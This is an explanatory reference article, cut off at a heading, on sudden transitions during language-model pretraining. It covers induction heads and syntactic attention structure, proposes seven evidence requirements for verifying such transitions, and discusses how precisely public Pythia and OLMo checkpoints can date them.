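# Abrupt Changes in Language-Model Pretraining That Still Lack a Verified Mechanism

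## What is a training transition, and which ones in language models are already explained?

A training transition is a change in a language model's behaviour or internal structure that happens within a small part of its training. Most learning in these models is gradual, and the average error falls along a smooth curve. But some abilities and internal structures appear so quickly that a graph of them over training looks like a step. Researchers often call these changes phase changes or phase transitions, by loose analogy with melting ice. They study them partly to understand how networks learn, and partly because they worry that a dangerous ability could appear suddenly between two safety checks.

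The best-explained transition is the formation of induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. One other transition, in a different type of model, has a less complete explanation. The remaining reports usually give either roughly when the change occurred or a plausible mechanism, but rarely both.

### How a language model trains

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. After each batch of training text, an optimiser changes the model's weights slightly to lower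 the average loss. Each update is a step, and people measure the length of a training run in steps or in tokens processed.

Pretraining is a language model's long first training run, on general text. During the run, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Nearly everything known about transitions comes from comparing checkpoints. If a structure is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, it formed between them. That interval is called the bracket, and researchers can narrow it only if they have more checkpoints from within it.

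Almost all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, describes the transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads, then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. The stream at any depth is therefore the original encoding plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so researchers can ask what a single component contributed.

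Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between positions. A head computes three short vectors from each position's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current position and every earlier one by taking the dot product of the current position's query with each position's key. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to one and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Because keys come from the residual stream rather than from the token alone, what an early head writes there can change where a later head attends.

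A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablation, which means removing or neutralising it, running the model again, and seeing what the model can no longer do.

### Induction heads

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, a sensible guess for the next token is C, because C followed B earlier. A two-layer transformer can make this guess in two steps.

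In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. The head copies the earlier token's identity into the current position's residual stream, in a separate part from the current token's encoding.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "A came before" |
| 3 | C | "B came before" |
| 4 | A | "C came before" |
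| 5 | B | "A came before" |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, B. Its keys come from the notes in the right-hand column, so the query matches position 3, where the note is "B came before". The head attends to position 3, reads the token there, C, and raises the probability of C. The circuit works whatever tokens A, B and C are, including in sequences the model never saw in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the attention score between two positions depends only on the contents of those two positions. Without an earlier head, position 3 has no information about the B before it.

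Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked the emergence of this circuit in 34 transformers trained at Anthropic, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random string of tokens shown twice, where memorised phrases cannot help. The head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and raises that token's probability. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage.

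In every model with more than one layer, several changes occurred together early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In-context learning, measured as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th token, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training, regardless of model size. Induction heads appeared. The loss curve, which otherwise only flattens, had a visible bump where loss temporarily fell faster. The models' overall predictions also began to change in a different direction, as shown by a sharp turn in a two-dimensional plot of their losses on 10,000 fixed tokens. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

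The changes in the models' predictions fit the circuit well. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last fragment of "The Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and they now predicted it again. This error is stronger evidence than the improvement, because a copying mechanism must produce it and better general knowledge of English probably would not.

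Changes that happen together may still share some other cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may be first learning to use the output of one layer in another, with induction heads only one of several results. Timing is also weaker evidence in the large models than it appears from the graphs, because those runs have only 14 or 15 saved copies each, at doubling intervals, and at most one falls inside the window. The small models have 200 copies, one for about every 50 million tokens, and they change somewhat earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. This range overlaps with the end of the learning-rate warm-up, the opening phase in which the optimiser's steps grow to full size. The warm-up cannot be the whole cause, though, since the one-layer models went through it too and had no transition.

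Two experiments take the case beyond timing. For one of them Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key became a blend of the current position's key and the previous one's:

kⱼ → σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number learned for each head, and σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The "smeared key" already contains the previous-token information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. If induction drives the transition, one-layer models should now go through it and two-layer models should go through it sooner, and both happened. This is a training-time intervention, a change to the architecture, data, loss or weights during training that shows whether a transition moves, vanishes or comes early.

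The other experiment was ablation, repeated more than 50,000 times over heads and checkpoints. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In small models with MLPs the loss of induction heads also hurt, but an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, and the size of the damage is then no longer a clean measure of one head's share. For the large models there were no ablations at all, because of their cost. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly:

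| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads supply some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads supply most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replaced the attention patterns of heads in a two-layer model with idealised versions. An exact "attend to the token before" rule recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the previous-token head. A simple induction rule recovered about 65% for the induction head, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The standard description therefore accounts for nearly all of the previous-token head's effect but misses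 a fair amount of the induction head's.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies an even smaller transformer, small enough that 19 numbers describe its training. Three of them grow large and together form an induction circuit. The circuit formed slightly sooner without the other sixteen. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) suppressed induction heads instead, by adding a penalty on induction-like attention to the training loss of two-layer GPT-2-type models. The heads' matching scores stayed close to zero, and in-context learning fell.

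The point in training at which the induction-head circuit forms varies between models. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that it forms abruptly at 1 to 4 billion tokens in two Pythia models, whose checkpoints are public, which roughly matches the timing in Anthropic's models. In the small models that Aoyama and Wilcox trained, however, the change came at around 64 million tokens. The timing also shifted with batch size, because it depends on the number of updates as well as the amount of text. Work such as *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) now aims to predict when the circuit will form.

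Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also performs induction in another way, in which a head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token, copies its position and moves one place forward. A high induction score at a checkpoint therefore does not show which circuit has formed.

### Syntactic attention structure

The other explained case comes from BERT, which is trained to guess hidden tokens, about 15% of each passage, from the text on both sides rather than to predict the next token. In trained models of this type, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "birds build ugly nests", one head might link the object "nests" to its verb "build", and another might link the adjective "ugly" to its noun "nests". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure, and in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* they asked when it forms and whether it does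 anything.

They trained BERT from scratch with three random seeds, which set a run's starting weights, data order or both. To measure the structure, they picked the best attention head for each grammatical relation and counted how often that head's strongest link joined a word to its grammatical parent. To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

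In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the drop began, the measure of attention structure rose sharply and then levelled off. Grammatical accuracy jumped shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with continuous scores. This addressed a common objection, that pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden.

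They then added a term to the loss that either rewards attention between grammatically connected words or penalizes it, which suppresses the structure. The figures below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

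Suppressing the structure throughout training removed the jump in grammatical ability and left the model permanently worse. The suppressed model still kept 17 of the 24 points by which ordinary BERT beats guessing on BLiMP, so much of what BLiMP tests can be learned without the structure. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. They also acknowledge that the model eventually finds substitutes for part of what it lost.

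The remaining two rows of the table suggest that the structure has both benefits and drawbacks. Rewarding it did not improve grammar and led to a much higher loss. Suppressing it briefly made it appear sooner and more strongly, with a small advantage that faded in longer training. When the suppression lasted too long, the models developed a different strategy at around 6,000 steps, apparently one that relies on more distant context. After that change, the structure never formed in the usual burst, even once the penalty was removed.

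None of this was visible in finished models. Across 25 fully trained BERTs that differed only in their seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with grammatical accuracy. Someone who studied only those models would have called the structure a by-product. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure may only need to reach a certain strength, and that further differences would not matter if all 25 models had reached it.

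This explanation is less detailed than the one for induction heads, because nobody has traced, step by step, how attention to a grammatical neighbour turns into a preference for "themselves" over "himself". Chen and colleagues concede that the penalty may also disturb something that merely accompanies the structure, but point out that grammar always improved after the structure formed, even when they made it form earlier or later. Aoyama and Wilcox provide some independent support. In their GPT-2-type models, which do predict the next token, the same penalty lowered both the structure and the BLiMP score.

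### Why two cases are too few

Explained transitions are also useful because researchers have begun to build general methods for finding stages in training without knowing in advance what to look for. One such method uses the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the permitted difference in loss goes to zero. The coefficient is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without affecting the loss, so it also serves as a measure of the model's complexity.

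Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints of a two-layer language model without MLPs and put a stage boundary wherever the curve went flat. After setting the boundaries, they looked for what had changed in each of the five stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it learned common short phrases and began to use word position. Previous-token heads formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads between 8,500 and 17,000. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

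The third and fourth stages are a real test because earlier work on the same architecture had already identified the circuit and the order in which it assembles. No such knowledge was available for the fifth stage. Something may have formed there that no one thought to measure, or the boundary may mean nothing, and we can't tell which from the curve alone. Even the matches in the first two stages are weaker evidence than they seem, since a search through enough measurements will usually find something that changed at about the right time.

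A worthless method can easily match a known change by luck. Suppose a method places four boundaries in a run, and a boundary counts as correct if a known change lies within 5% of the run's length on either side. The four boundaries then cover up to 40% of the run, so a worthless method has up to a 40% chance of matching a single known change. The chance of matching every change falls to at most 16% with two unrelated changes and about 1% with five. Precise dates for the known changes also make lucky matches less likely, because they allow a narrower margin.

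It is also unclear whether the two existing cases are separate. Aoyama and Wilcox measured induction heads and syntactic attention structure in the same models, and they treat both as signs of a single transition. If they are right, a method that detects one has largely detected the other, so the two cases provide roughly one independent test in ordinary language models.

The field has few verified transitions. A transition is verified when an intervention has shown its mechanism and its date is known within stated limits. Other reported transitions are candidates. Some candidates are worth verifying because they differ from the two explained cases, which both occur early in training and visibly affect the overall loss. A detection method could pass every test available today and still miss any change that happens later or is too small to show in the overall loss.

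## What evidence would verify a transition?

A report of a transition usually includes three claims: something inside the model changed, the change was sudden, and it gave the model a new ability. Any of these can be false while the other two are true. The seven requirements below are meant to test all three. They are this reference's own synthesis, based on the methods researchers used to study induction heads and the objections to those methods.

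| Requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. A mechanism stated precisely enough to be wrong | An explanation that would fit any result |
| 2. Ablation or patching, with matched random controls, showing that the mechanism does the work after the change and not before | A component that does nothing special, or that already did the same work earlier |
| 3. A behaviour that changes with the mechanism | An internal change that makes no difference to what the model does |
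| 4. A date with a bracket | Two changes that seem simultaneous only because the checkpoints are far apart |
| 5. Abruptness tested against a smooth curve | Gradual improvement that the scoring makes look sudden |
| 6. A training-time intervention that moves, prevents or hastens the change | A third change that produced both the mechanism and the behaviour |
| 7. Replication across seeds | An accident of one training run |

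### Mechanism and function

"The model learns to use context" is barely a mechanism, since almost any improvement would be consistent with it. The induction account specifies where the head attends and which token it promotes, so it also predicts particular mistakes. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* makes a prediction that is even easier to refute. It proves that in a simplified transformer, where only the three numbers of the induction circuit can change, these numbers grow in a fixed order and the time they take rises with the square of the context length. Training runs could test whether doubling a long context roughly quadruples that time.

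Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the evidence must be precise about which one formed. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. One solution checks that the brackets nest properly, and another only checks that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. Both fit the training data perfectly, so a jump in training accuracy could not show which had formed.

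Ablation can help show whether a behavior depends on a particular part of a network, but removing almost any part does some damage, so the effect must be compared with that of removing other parts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little or no harm.

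Results for a single head are less clear. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares removing a model's top induction head with removing each of 24 random heads. In three models, removing the induction head hurt copying the most, which gives a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 comparisons. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or absent. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the head, or more, so comparing a head only with other heads can make it look more special than it is.

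Ablation can also miss a component that matters. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads in each layer. Accuracy stayed at around 98% when they removed the strongest induction head, and also when they kept that head and removed every other head in its layer. Several heads were doing the same job, so removing any one of them had little effect. Researchers therefore need to remove heads in groups and also test what one head can do alone.

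The same tests have to cover checkpoints from before the change, because a component cannot explain the jump if removing it hurts the ability just as much before the jump as after. Another check is patching, in which researchers copy a component's output from one checkpoint into another and see what changes. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. They then measured each later head's prefix-matching score, the share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head would copy. The highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so previous-token information alone produced only a faint version of the induction pattern.

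The behaviour measured should be as specific as the proposed mechanism. Şahin and colleagues examined the usual measure of in-context learning, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. It jumped in their ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, but the jump disappeared when they included only tokens that copying could not predict. The usual measure mostly tracks copying, so a jump in it is little evidence of other ways of learning from context.

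### Date and abruptness

Researchers can date a change only to the interval between two checkpoints. If they have checkpoints only every billion tokens, two changes half a billion tokens apart can fall in the same interval and look simultaneous. Without knowing the interval, a reader cannot tell whether a mechanism appeared before or after the ability it supposedly explains.

Scoring can also create a jump. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. If it has a 50% chance of getting each token right, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The success rate stays near zero and then rises sharply, though the model may have improved steadily. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported jumps, but point out that others appear in continuous measures such as the loss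 on individual examples.

Even on a continuous measure, a steep but ordinary learning curve can look like a step. A better test of abruptness is to fit a smooth curve and a curve with a sudden change to some of the checkpoints, then see which predicts the remaining checkpoints better. The result applies only to the quantity measured. Barez and colleagues note that many heads can each develop gradually while their combined effect on performance rises sharply.

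### Why ablating a finished model is not enough

Ablating parts of a finished model shows what the model depends on now. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head can show that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, but not that its formation caused the ability to develop. The ability may have first arisen through another mechanism that the head later replaced, or one earlier change may have made both the head and the ability possible. Even if the head caused the ability, the model might have acquired it at the same time by another route had the head never formed.

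Ablating only the finished model can also miss components that mattered earlier. In Singh and colleagues' network, first-layer heads contributed directly to the answer early in training, but by the end, cutting that direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Ablating the finished model would suggest that the spare induction heads were unnecessary, but although the network could learn the task with only one head in its second layer, it learned more slowly.

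Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint is much better than doing it at only one, because it shows what the model depended on throughout training. But it still describes only a single unaltered run. Researchers have to alter the training to find out what caused the change.

### Ways to intervene during training

In the basic design, which Barez and colleagues call a forked run, researchers start two or more continuations from the same checkpoint, change one factor, and compare the results. They can also make the change at the start of training. The timing matters because poor data early in training can cause lasting deficits that the same data would not cause later.

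One option is to change the architecture, as Olsson and colleagues did with their smeared keys. With this change, even one-layer models went through the transition, which counts against the idea that the jump in small models comes from learning to combine layers in general rather than from induction. But smeared keys would help with anything that depends on the previous token, so the result doesn't show that induction was the only ability to benefit. It also doesn't show that ordinary models go through the transition in the same way. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as weak for large models.

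Researchers can also add a penalty to the loss whenever a chosen attention pattern appears. If the pattern does not form and the ability suffers, the ability probably depends on the pattern during training. However, the penalty affects where a head attends, not what it does with the information, and the model may find another way to do the same job. The penalty also competes with the main training objective, so a fair comparison needs an equally strong penalty on an unrelated pattern.

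Aoyama and Wilcox acknowledge that their penalty may not have fully suppressed induction heads. These heads may respond to similar tokens as well as identical ones, and nobody knows how similar the tokens must be, so they applied the penalty to repeated sequences of random tokens. They confirmed the suppression with a prefix-matching score that uses the same kind of sequence, so the penalty and the score could both have missed a head that worked only on natural text. In-context learning did fall, which suggests that the penalty had an effect.

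Researchers can also change what the model learns from the data. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text but left out the loss on any token that the model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. This removed about 32% of the training signal. They trained a control model with the loss left out at the same number of random positions. After 5,000 steps, the model trained without the copying signal completed repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the control and 93.7% for a model trained normally.

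The sudden rise in induction heads also disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the altered model only one did, and it took 1,800 steps to develop. The altered model still learned to complete lists such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where the answer does not appear in the text. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples could not contain the answer, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%, and the ability emerged at about the same time in both models.

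This is good evidence that the reward for copying drives the jump, and that this other kind of learning from context does not need the jump. Some matching heads remained, though, so the other kind may still need some induction heads. The random control also accounts only for the amount of missing signal. Tokens that a model can copy differ from other tokens in many ways, so the altered model may have failed to learn other things from them.

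Wang and Murfet changed the weight given to particular tokens in a model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to tokens associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. An effect in both directions is more convincing than suppression alone, because almost any serious disruption to training can stop a circuit from forming, but few would make it form sooner.

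### Clamped activations

Singh and colleagues ran the most detailed interventions. They held parts of a network's internal activity at chosen values throughout training, a method they call clamping. It lets researchers supply one part of a circuit in perfect form from the start and watch how the model learns the rest.

The model learned from handwritten characters rather than text. Each sequence showed two labelled characters, then a third from the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. At first the model chose between the two labels at random and was right half the time. Then its loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

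A simple calculation shows why clamping can explain such a drop. Suppose a task needs three parts, with strengths a, b and c, and the model succeeds when their product reaches 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

and ordinary training changes a at the rate

(1 − abc) · bc

If all three strengths start at 0.1, bc is only 0.01, so a barely grows at first. The other two grow just as slowly. As each one increases, it speeds up the other two, until all three rise quickly and the loss drops sharply. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, a grows at the rate 1 − a, which is about ninety times faster at first, and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau.

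Singh and colleagues studied a version of this with vectors, which also shows a limit of testing checkpoints. If researchers train the model normally and insert perfect values of *b* and *c* only when they test each checkpoint, *a* still seems to jump, because *b* and *c* held back its growth during training. Only a run with *b* and *c* fixed throughout shows that *a* has no jump of its own.

They then applied the method to the real circuit, using a single induction head.

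| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Suddenly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Suddenly, in much the same way |
| The full output of the previous-token step | Matching and copying | Suddenly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
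| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden change arises because three parts develop together: carrying the previous token forward, matching it, and copying the answer. Separating these parts also helped explain delays in the full transition. Adding more classes of character delayed it because matching took longer to learn, though copying did not. Adding more possible labels also delayed it, but by slowing copying rather than matching.

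Clamping can therefore identify which part delays a transition, which is hard to do with a penalty or a change of data. But it works only if researchers know the circuit well enough to specify its perfect activity, so it helps little with a candidate that has no proposed mechanism. Clamps can also have side effects. Supplying the previous-token step made the task somewhat easier, because it separated information that the network normally has to untangle. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads had been helping with copying. Nobody has yet shown that the same three parts set the timing in a large language model trained on text.

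### Transplanted weights

Researchers can also copy a circuit's weights from a trained donor model into a new one. If the new model gains the ability early, the circuit can provide it without the rest of the donor's training. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) found that a transplanted induction circuit gave a new model 79% of the donor's head start, compared with 37% for random heads from the same layers.

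A failed transplant is harder to interpret because components pass information through the residual stream, and each training run stores information in its own directions in that stream. Singh and colleagues fixed a network's first layer to weights from a fully trained network and let the second layer learn. The second layer learned much faster if the trained network had started from the same seed. All the transplanted layers worked well, but those from other seeds wrote their results in directions that the new network was not ready to read.

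A successful transplant shows that a finished circuit helps, but it does not show why the circuit forms when it does in ordinary training, or whether it forms suddenly.

### Replication and circular evidence

A transition seen in one run may be an accident of that run. Barez and colleagues report that abilities usually emerge at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially. A transition that appears in three runs out of three could still be absent from most runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as low as 37%. Ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74%. Researchers also need to check whether the same function appears in each run, rather than whether the same head performs it. When Fittschen and colleagues trained one set of starting weights three times, with new embeddings, tokenisers and data order each time, no head was an induction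 head in all three models.

Replicating a result does not fix circular evidence. Suppose a detection method places a stage boundary at step 8,000. Researchers study the model around that step, find something that changed, and count the boundary as a success for the method. This reasoning is circular because they used the method to decide where to look. The change can support the method only if other evidence shows that the transition is real.

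Work on susceptibilities includes both kinds of evidence. A susceptibility estimates how much a component's contribution to the loss would change if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of example. *Structural Inference* (2025) reports that one of the main patterns in these numbers separates the induction circuit from the other heads in a small language model in all four seeds. Researchers had already identified that circuit by other means, so the method passed a test it could have failed.

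*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses susceptibilities to map the same type of model as it develops. The map shows the induction circuit and a structure related to spacing in the text. Wang and Murfet later altered the training data to stunt the spacing structure, and grew a similar one for delimiters. These experiments show that susceptibilities respond predictably to the data, which is all that Wang and Murfet claim. The experiments cannot show that the model has a separate mechanism for spacing, because susceptibilities were used both to find the structure and to measure the result.

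To avoid circular reasoning, researchers could remove the proposed components and test the model on spacing with a measure chosen in advance, preferably in seeds not used in the discovery. A second detection method would help only if it did not depend on the same assumptions. Predicting a transition before it happened would also help, but Barez and colleagues note that nobody has done this with methods based on the local learning coefficient, which have so far matched transitions to known events only after training.

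Known transitions can lose their value as tests of a method. If researchers adjust the method's settings until it finds induction heads, finding them no longer shows that the method works.

### Grading the induction-head case

Induction heads do well on these requirements, but no requirement is fully met in models of every size.

| Requirement | Grade | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Precise mechanism | Met in small models | Exact in simplified transformers. Less complete in trained language models, where some heads also match longer sequences and GPT-2 may use a second method |
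| Ablation with controls, before and after | Met in small models | Olsson and colleagues removed each head at successive checkpoints. In larger models, tests with random controls cover only finished models |
| Matching behaviour | Met for copying | The results of Şahin and colleagues count against extending the claim to all learning from context |
| Date with a bracket | Partly met | Checkpoints about 50 million tokens apart in small models, but doubling intervals in Anthropic's large ones |
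| Abruptness | Partly met | Jumps appear in continuous measures, and the loss curve has a visible bump. A comparison with a fitted smooth curve would be stronger |
| Training-time intervention | Met | Changes to architecture, loss, data and activations all affect the transition. The largest of these models is far smaller than current ones |
| Replication across seeds | Partly met | Several small studies use three or four seeds. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once |

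The evidence is graded weakest on the date, the abruptness and the seeds, the requirements that matter most to someone testing a method for finding stages in training. Olsson and colleagues saw the transition in every model with more than one layer, including small models trained only on books. But models of different sizes are not repeated runs of one model, and all their models that shared a dataset were trained on the same examples in the same order. Their results therefore can't show how much the date would vary if only the seed changed. Şahin and colleagues ran two extra seeds and saw similar trends, but those runs also used different hardware and numerical precision.

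The evidence also comes from different models. The exact mechanism comes from two-layer transformers, the clamping results come from a network that labels handwritten characters, and the best test of altered data comes from a model with 1 billion parameters. No model has passed all seven tests. Anyone who uses induction heads to check a detection method on a large model assumes that findings from small models still apply.

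Of the missing evidence, repeated runs with different random seeds would take the least compute to obtain. Olsson and colleagues' small models trained for only 10,000 steps, so a laboratory could repeat one of those runs with ten different seeds, save checkpoints often during the transition, and report how much its timing varies.

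## How precisely can a transition be dated from saved checkpoints?

How precisely a transition in a public model can be dated depends on which checkpoints the developers saved. In Pythia, a family of models used in many studies of training, the first strong induction head appears between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens, and the developers released no weights from inside that interval. The date also depends on the rule used to read it off a curve, and two reasonable rules can put the same change in different intervals.

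### The public checkpoint series

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained each Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens of English text, in 143,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens each. The release page for *pythia-160m-seed1*, which is typical, lists 154 checkpoints: the untrained weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every 1,000th step.

The original suite has one run per model size. To measure how much training varies, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 runs in *PolyPythias*, using the same checkpoint schedule and nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. EleutherAI's full *PolyPythias* model list includes six more runs at 160 million parameters. Three change only the data order and three change only the starting weights, so researchers can separate the two effects.

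The first public checkpoints of the OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), come later in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and with OLMoE, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. The first public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE.

According to the project's code repository, Ai2's *OLMo*, the newer OLMo 2 models have checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The original release of the 1B model on the model-hosting site Hugging Face seems to have fewer. A supplementary release, Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps. Only those at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 are also in the original release, which suggests that the original checkpoints are 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, apart.

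| Series | First checkpoint after training starts | Spacing | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 1 (2 million tokens) | Doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | One per size |
| PolyPythias | Step 1 | Same as Pythia | Nine more at each of five sizes |
| OLMo 1B | Step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) | Every 1,000 steps | One |
| OLMoE | Step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) | 5,000 steps between the first two that Xu used | One |
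| OLMo 2 1B on Hugging Face | Step 10,000 (21 billion tokens) | Every 10,000 steps in the early part | One |
| OLMo 2 1B early training | Step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) | Every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps | One rerun |

If a structure already exists at the first checkpoint, researchers know only the latest date at which it could have formed. Xu found induction heads in OLMoE's first checkpoint, so they formed within the first 20 billion tokens. Before using a newer open release, such as Olmo 3 or the Swiss Apertus models, it helps to check how early its checkpoints begin.

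Ai2 made the early-training checkpoints after the original run, by training again from the same untrained weights. The rerun differs slightly from the original because large training systems do not repeat their calculations exactly. A transition dated from these checkpoints may therefore have happened at a different step in the original run.

For *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained the Pythia model with 160 million parameters for 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. They wanted to date a temporary dip in which the model does worse than chance at choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. Their paper, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), lists the 1,000-step gaps between the released checkpoints as a limit on dating such changes. In the dense run, the dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850. The new run's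 loss stayed within 0.056 of the released model's from step 2,000 onward, but the two differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, and the runs are least alike in the period when induction heads form.

Checkpoint labels can also mislead. According to Pythia Paths, a third-party guide to the releases, an early version of three Pythia models used batches twice as large, and EleutherAI doubled the step labels to compensate. In those files, "step 1000" means the 500th update. The guide also warns that until February 2026, the 14- and 31-million-parameter models usually treated as the first seed were trained on deduplicated text, unlike the other nine seeds. EleutherAI's release page for *Pythia-14M-deduped* confirms that this version of the smallest model was trained only on deduplicated text. A comparison of all ten seeds at those sizes may therefore confuse the effect of the data with the effect of the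 seed.

### What the extra seeds show

Comparing runs with different seeds can show how much a transition's date varies, but only down to the checkpoint spacing. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states, and recorded when each run changed state. In the models with 160 million parameters, every run first changed state at step 2,000, so the standard deviation was zero. But the checkpoints there are 1,000 steps apart, so the real dates could differ by up to 1,000 steps. The learning-rate warm-up also ends at around that step in every run, which could explain the agreement without any shared change in what the models had learned.

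The models with 410 million parameters made the same transition at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even after van der Wal and colleagues excluded two unstable runs. The date from one such run would be a poor guide to the date in another. These states are also only patterns in the weights, and van der Wal and colleagues suggest that linking them to circuits may require interventions during training.

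They also found that models of every size begin to improve on benchmark questions around step 1,000, and linked this to the formation of induction heads. To save computation, they tested only steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000 in that part of training, so the improvement could have begun anywhere between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

### Three rules for reading a date off a curve

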